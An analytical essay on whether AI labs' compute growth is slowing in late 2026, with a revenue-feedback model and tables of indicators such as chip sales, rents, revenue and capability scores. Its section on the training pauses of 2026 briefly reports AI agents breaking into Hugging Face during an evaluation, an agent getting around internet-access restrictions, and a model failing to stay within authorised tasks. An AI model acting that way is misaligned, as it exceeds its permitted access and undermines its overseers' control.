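For now, the evidence supports Epoch's claim. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as were on sale, in a week when technology shares were falling. Understanding AI also considers the case for an AI bubble weaker than a year ago, because AI revenue has grown faster than investment. But investors' enthusiasm in November 2026 followed nine months of very fast revenue growth, so it doesn't show how they would react to a few bad quarters, when the money feedback would matter most. Epoch's claim is about the near term, and the objection applies better to 2028 and later, when the labs will need much more money.

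### A simple model of the money feedback

Suppose that each 1-point fall in compute growth lowers revenue growth by 0.5 points, and that each point of lost revenue growth lowers later compute growth by 0.6 points. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A 1-point fall in compute growth then leads to a further fall of 0.3 points (0.5 × 0.6), which leads to another of 0.09 points, and so on. The total is:

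1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.4

The feedback makes the slowdown about 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise have been.

Growth is measured here in points, each one hundredth of a unit on the natural logarithmic scale, so 4x a year is about 139 points and 2x is about 69. In the hypothetical lab, a shortage of electricity or chips first cuts compute growth from 4x to 2x a year, a fall of about 69 points.

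| Stage | Further fall (points) | Total fall (points) | Compute growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original slowdown | 69 | 69 | 2.0x |
| First round of feedback | 21 | 90 | 1.6x |
| Second round | 6 | 96 | 1.5x |
| All later rounds | 3 | 99 | 1.5x |

With these numbers, the lab's compute growth would settle at about 1.5x a year instead of 2x. Revenue growth would fall by half of 99 log points, from 3x a year to about 1.8x. Most of the extra slowdown would come in the first round of feedback, but even that round would take a year or more because labs order compute far in advance.

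The result is sensitive to both numbers. The table gives the total slowdown as a multiple of the original one.

| Revenue growth lost per point of compute growth | 0.2 points of compute growth lost per point of revenue growth | 0.6 points | 1.0 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 5.0 |

If the product of the two numbers were 1 or more, each round would be at least as large as the last, and the slowdown would continue until something outside the model stopped it.

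The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb provides some evidence about how compute affects revenue. It implies that halving compute growth would reduce revenue growth from 3x a year to between 1.7x and 2.3x. If so, each point of compute growth would be worth 0.4 to 0.8 points of revenue growth. The effect would be smaller in the first year or two, and larger for a lab that slowed down while its rivals didn't.

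Higher prices during a shortage would soften the effect on revenue. If a lab sells 10% fewer tokens at a 10% higher price, its revenue falls by only 1%. But chip owners raise their prices too, which can reduce how much compute that revenue buys. Patel reports that Google pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia chips, roughly twice the going rate for short-term rentals, which had risen 40% since February. Anthropic spent about half of its third-quarter compute budget on short-term capacity. If rents for that half rose by 30%, the same budget would buy about 12% less compute.

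The effect of revenue on compute is harder to estimate, and it can change suddenly. In 2025, Anthropic's compute spending was well above its revenue, so slightly lower revenue would have had little effect on that spending as long as investors stayed confident. Cash reserves and signed contracts keep the effect small for a year or two. It would grow if lenders lost confidence, if guarantors ran out of money, or if fixed bills took up most of a lab's revenue. For example, if a lab expected $100 billion of revenue and had $80 billion of fixed costs, a 10% revenue shortfall would halve the amount left for expansion, from $20 billion to $10 billion.

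The cause of the slowdown also matters. If a lab can't get enough electricity or chips, it probably has more money than it can spend on them. Slower revenue growth then wouldn't reduce its compute further until money became the tighter limit. If the slowdown started because investors stopped paying, any lost revenue would slow compute growth further.

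## Which measurements would show a slowdown, and what do they show now?

A lab that cuts its chip orders today keeps receiving chips from earlier orders for a year or more. Chip sales and cloud companies' spending plans should therefore show a slowdown first. The slowdown would then reach the labs' capacity, then customers' prices and usage limits, then new models, and finally revenue. A surge in demand can alter this sequence, as it did in early 2026, when prices and usage limits changed first.

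No publisher gives a numerical definition of a slowdown. Most thresholds in the table below correspond to compute doubling each year instead of quadrupling, as at the hypothetical lab. Because chips keep improving, spending on them has to rise only about 54% a year for new compute to double, and a lab can double its compute with only about 1.5 times the power capacity.

| Indicator | Publisher | Latest reading | Published after | Sign of a slowdown |
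|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip shipments | Nvidia; Epoch AI for all chipmakers | New compute up 2.5x a year (October 2026) | 1–2 months | Below 2x a year for two quarters |
| Capex | Cloud companies | $230 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 1 month | Plans for 2027 below about $1.3 trillion |
| Labs' power capacity | OpenAI, Epoch AI | OpenAI at 1.9 gigawatts (end of 2025) | 1–9 months | Growth below 1.5x in a year |
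| Labs' share of world compute | Epoch AI | 15–20% for OpenAI and Anthropic (end of 2025) | 5–9 months | No rise in a year |
| Chip rental prices | Price-data firms | B200 up about 120% since January (October 2026) | Days | A lasting rise if supply is short, or a fall if demand is weak |
| Usage limits and uptime | Labs | Anthropic doubled coding limits (May 2026) | Hours or days | Tighter limits for over a month |
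| Token prices | Labs | New OpenAI model at half the price of two others (October 2026) | None | No fall at a given quality for six months |
| Training compute | Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 (July 2025) | Months, or never | Largest run grows less than 2x a year |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 166 (September 2026) | Weeks | Best score rises less than 10 points a year |
| 50% time horizon | METR | At least 16 hours (May 2026) | Weeks or months | Doubling takes more than 5 months |
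| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic; press reports for OpenAI | $27 billion, up 48% in a quarter (third quarter of 2026) | 1–2 months | Growth below 19% for two quarters |
| Revenue per gigawatt | Outside estimates | Anthropic about $20 billion a year, OpenAI about $10 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 1–2 months | A rise if supply is short, or a fall if demand is weak |

### Chips and data centres

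Chip sales show no slowdown yet. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, 110% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). If each dollar bought 30% more computing power than a year earlier, the computing power Nvidia sold grew about 2.7-fold (2.1 × 1.3), close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold for all chipmakers.

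Epoch AI found hints in October that growth in new compute had slowed further since 2024, but they weren't statistically significant. Customers may simply have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which wasn't yet in the sales data. Rubin then brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, which makes a temporary lull more likely. Epoch's next estimate should settle whether the slowdown was temporary. An older Epoch page gives growth of 3.3x a year, but that figure covers the total stock of compute since 2022, including the 2023 boom. The lower figure for new chips therefore isn't evidence of a recent drop.

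Google's chips are arriving even faster. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to about 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The third-quarter shipments provided more computing power than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

Nvidia's orders from its suppliers would show a slowdown earlier than its sales. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters. But the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts, so it reflects Nvidia's worries about memory more than the number of chips it will ship. Nvidia has committed $203 billion for its next financial year, or about $51 billion a quarter, compared with $69 billion for the current quarter. It will probably order more for next year, but the commitments alone don't guarantee growth.

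The mix of Nvidia's customers is a possible warning. Sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71% in a year, while sales to smaller AI clouds and other businesses rose 195%. Many of the smaller clouds rely heavily on debt. Asianet Newsable reported that their shares were among the hardest hit in October, when investors began to doubt that AI data centres would earn enough. If lenders became more cautious too, sales would weaken first in the fastest-growing part of Nvidia's business.

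Capex plans are harder to interpret. If the five largest cloud companies' spending rose 54% a year from its third-quarter level, it would total about $1.3 trillion in 2027. Analysts expect "over $1 trillion", which could be above or below that threshold. Exactly $1 trillion would average $250 billion a quarter, only 9% above the third-quarter level. The companies' annual plans, usually announced in late January and early February, will be the first good test of whether compute growth is about to slow.

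Four of the five companies now spend more on capex than their operations bring in, so they may have to revise their plans if credit becomes expensive, even if they still want the chips.

Figures for the labs' own capacity are published late. OpenAI disclosed its end-of-2025 power capacity in January, but Epoch AI's estimates for five labs didn't come out until September. OpenAI would need only about 2.8 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to have doubled its compute in a year, and forecasters expect it to have 5 to 6. If it starts 2027 with 5.5 gigawatts, it would need about 8 by the end of that year to double its compute again and about 16 to quadruple it. Its internal forecast is roughly 12.

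### Prices, models and revenue

Chip rental prices suggest compute is scarce. The H200, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2024, cost 160% more to rent in late October than in January, according to Asianet Newsable. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive. Old chips normally lose value every year, so a rise suggests buyers can't get enough new ones. By 28 November, a B200 cost an estimated $9.52 an hour, up 4.7% in a week, while the newer B300 had fallen 5.7% to $10.85 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026), though one week's fall in one chip's price is weak evidence of a trend.

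Token prices have been falling. PYMNTS reports that in October OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for high-volume work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two other models in its range. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If customers had used the models just as much at the old prices, revenue would have grown about 51% instead of 47%. Lower prices therefore explain very little of the slowdown from about 145% growth the quarter before.

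Capability was still rising at its recent pace in September, when GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166 points, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. If halving compute growth slows capability gains by a quarter to a half, the score would rise 7 to 10.5 points a year. Such a change would take about a year to detect. After six months, the difference between 14 and 10.5 points a year would be less than GPT-6 Astra's 2-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

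Another measurement is how far open models, which anyone can download, trail the labs' closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that open models had trailed closed ones by four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. The gap should shrink if the frontier labs slow down and other developers don't, but it could also shrink because open developers get better at imitating the leading models.

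Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $71 billion on 30 September to $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. That is growth of 14% a month, or almost 5x a year. The table's threshold of 19% a quarter is equivalent to doubling each year. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb implies roughly that rate of revenue growth for a lab whose compute growth has halved.

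### Telling the causes apart

Compute growth can slow because chips or electricity are scarce, customers don't want more AI, labs need fewer chips for the same work, or a lab decides to hold back. Progress can also slow if training pauses while compute keeps growing. Each cause should produce a different combination of measurements.

| Cause | Chip rental prices | Labs' capacity | Tokens and revenue | New models |
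|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short supply | Rise | Full, with customers rationed | Grow more slowly than demand | Late if research loses chips |
| Weak demand | Fall | Partly idle | Growth slows despite price cuts | On time at first |
| Better efficiency | Level or falling | Enough for customers | Keep growing while compute growth slows | On time |
| Deliberate pause | Little change | Chips move to other work | Keep growing | Late |

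Rising rental prices show a shortage of chips but not necessarily a slowdown in supply, because a sudden rise in demand makes chips more expensive even when supply is growing as fast as ever. If shipments are still growing 2.5x a year while rental prices rise, demand has grown faster than supply. If shipment growth has slowed too, supply is probably the cause.

Falling chip rents are also ambiguous, because a large delivery of Rubin chips could lower rents for older chips while total use keeps rising. Weak demand would also show up in token volumes. OpenRouter's data give outsiders a partial view of these volumes, though its users may switch models more readily than large companies do.

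Efficiency gains and weak demand can both lead a lab to order fewer chips, but they affect its sales differently. A lab whose models need half as much compute can serve the same customers with fewer chips, so its token sales and revenue keep growing. S&P Global Energy, which publishes prices for oil, gas and electricity, has begun to assess GPU rental prices daily, both per chip-hour and per million output tokens. If the price per token fell while the price per chip-hour stayed level, more efficient inference would be a likely reason.

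Revenue per dollar of compute also needs careful interpretation, because either idle chips or higher rents would lower it. Higher rents help to explain its fall at Anthropic in the third quarter. Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026) reports an estimate by the brokerage Ashika that Anthropic breaks even at $1.20 to $1.25. The ratio could therefore fall by more than a quarter from about $1.70 before operations lost money.

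The brokerage also expects the ratio to weaken temporarily in early 2027, when new data centres open before customers have filled them. For a few months, this would look just like weak demand, but rental prices and Anthropic's sales would help to distinguish the two. If rents stayed high and sales kept growing, the spare capacity would probably fill up, whereas falling rents and slowing sales would suggest that Anthropic had bought too much capacity.

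### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning on its latest models that was intended for deployment, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

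OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. This time the company stopped other training of its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

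Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that sales kept growing in the third quarter, by 47% at Anthropic and roughly 50% at OpenAI. Delayed training and a cancelled release alongside fast-growing sales are what one would expect from a deliberate pause.

But the third quarter is a weak test of how a pause affects revenue. Both labs released important models in early September, so customers still had something new to buy. OpenAI's second pause began only about ten days before the quarter ended, and any lost sales from GPT-6.1 Astra would fall in the fourth quarter or later.

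The pauses were also too short to show up clearly in capability scores. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, a two-week delay sets the Epoch Capabilities Index back by about half a point, and a one-month delay by 1.2 points. By 17 November, Epoch AI had tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which shared the top of the index with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Outsiders could hardly have detected the pauses without the companies' announcements and the news reports.

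A longer pause would be visible, but observers might mistake it for a shortage of compute. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of A.I. models", quoted in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If they did so for a year, the index would rise more slowly even if their compute kept quadrupling. So far, Anthropic's releases haven't become less frequent. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, and the company promoted its lower cost and higher speed.

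A chip shortage could also be mistaken for caution, because a lab that had run short might prefer to say it was being careful. A lab that stops a large training run out of caution frees chips that can serve customers, so it has no reason to tighten usage limits. If new models were late and usage limits became stricter at the same time, a shortage would be the more likely explanation.

### Which pattern fits late 2026?

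The current measurements best fit a chip shortage, but one caused by fast-growing demand rather than slower compute growth. Shipments are still growing faster than 2x a year, and rents for some chip models have more than doubled. Anthropic also bought short-term capacity, which it wouldn't have needed if it had idle chips. Nolan reports that this spending cut its adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15% in the third quarter.

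Usage data also suggest that demand isn't weak. In October, Asianet Newsable reported that OpenRouter's token volumes had jumped again after rising steeply since the spring. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged the use of AI, up from 4% in April. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The researchers don't pay those prices, so their use is little evidence of sales, but it adds to the demand for chips.

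Price cuts fit less well with strong demand, but they don't necessarily mean that demand is weak. SpaceX has cut what it charges smaller customers for chips, and both labs have lowered the prices of some models. Better efficiency allows a lab to charge less per task, and Jin reports that OpenAI cut prices to win customers from its competitors. If customers were losing interest, sales should have been flat after the price cuts, but OpenAI's growth sped up.

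Anthropic's 14% jump in October makes it less likely that demand for its products is nearing saturation, but one month of data isn't enough to rule that out. The fourth-quarter accounts will be more informative, especially if they show whether new capacity brought in new revenue or replaced expensive short-term rentals.

### How reliable are the readings?

Capability measures have become less useful for detecting a slowdown because METR's tasks are too short for the newest models. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its current tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. Those tasks therefore couldn't show whether horizons were still doubling every four months or had slowed to every eight, as they might if compute growth halved. Starting from 16 hours, a model released a year later would have a horizon of 128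 hours at the faster rate and about 45 hours at the slower one.

Models still have room to improve on other tests. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Repeating the test would show whether progress on practical work was slowing, though the tasks come from one small research organisation. Epoch also changed how it calculates its index in November, so comparisons over time should use scores from the same version.

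AI labs generally don't publish how much compute they use for training, so nobody outside them knows the figures for the newest models. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, but the largest run it lists is from July 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If growth since then continued at 5x a year, the largest run of November 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁷. At 2x a year, it would use about 1.3 × 10²⁷. This threefold difference would be easy to see if the labs published the figures.

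The size of the largest data centre is a partial substitute for figures on training compute. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. If it started to take a year or more to double, growth in training compute might be slowing too. But labs can spread one run over several sites or use a large site to serve customers, so the compute available at the largest site can differ from the compute used to train a model.

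Chip rental data also vary with the method. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price, from only 36 listings, was $3.53. Asianet Newsable and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* both rely on Ornn Data, but the first gives a 35% rise for the H100 since January and the second gives 54%. The second may be comparing October prices with what a depreciating chip should have cost, instead of with January's price. A change within one series is therefore more reliable than a comparison between two.

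Run rates are available sooner than accounts but are less reliable, as the mistaken $70 billion figure for OpenAI showed. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) attributes the figure to the company, while Business Today's earlier report attributed it to investors' own calculations. Anthropic's prospectus deserves more trust than a leak because errors in it carry more legal risk.

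Even accurate run rates can give a false alarm. The August figures from You and Bye imply that Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion. It therefore grew only about 9% by the end of September, which is equivalent to between 1.7x and 2.9x a year, depending on when the August figure was measured. It then grew 14% in October alone, so someone who looked only at late summer might have concluded too soon that growth had collapsed.

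A single lab's quarterly revenue is nearly as erratic. OpenAI's growth in the second quarter of 2026 was just below the 19% threshold, but the two labs' combined growth never came close to it. An industry-wide slowdown should reduce growth at both labs and last for at least two quarters.
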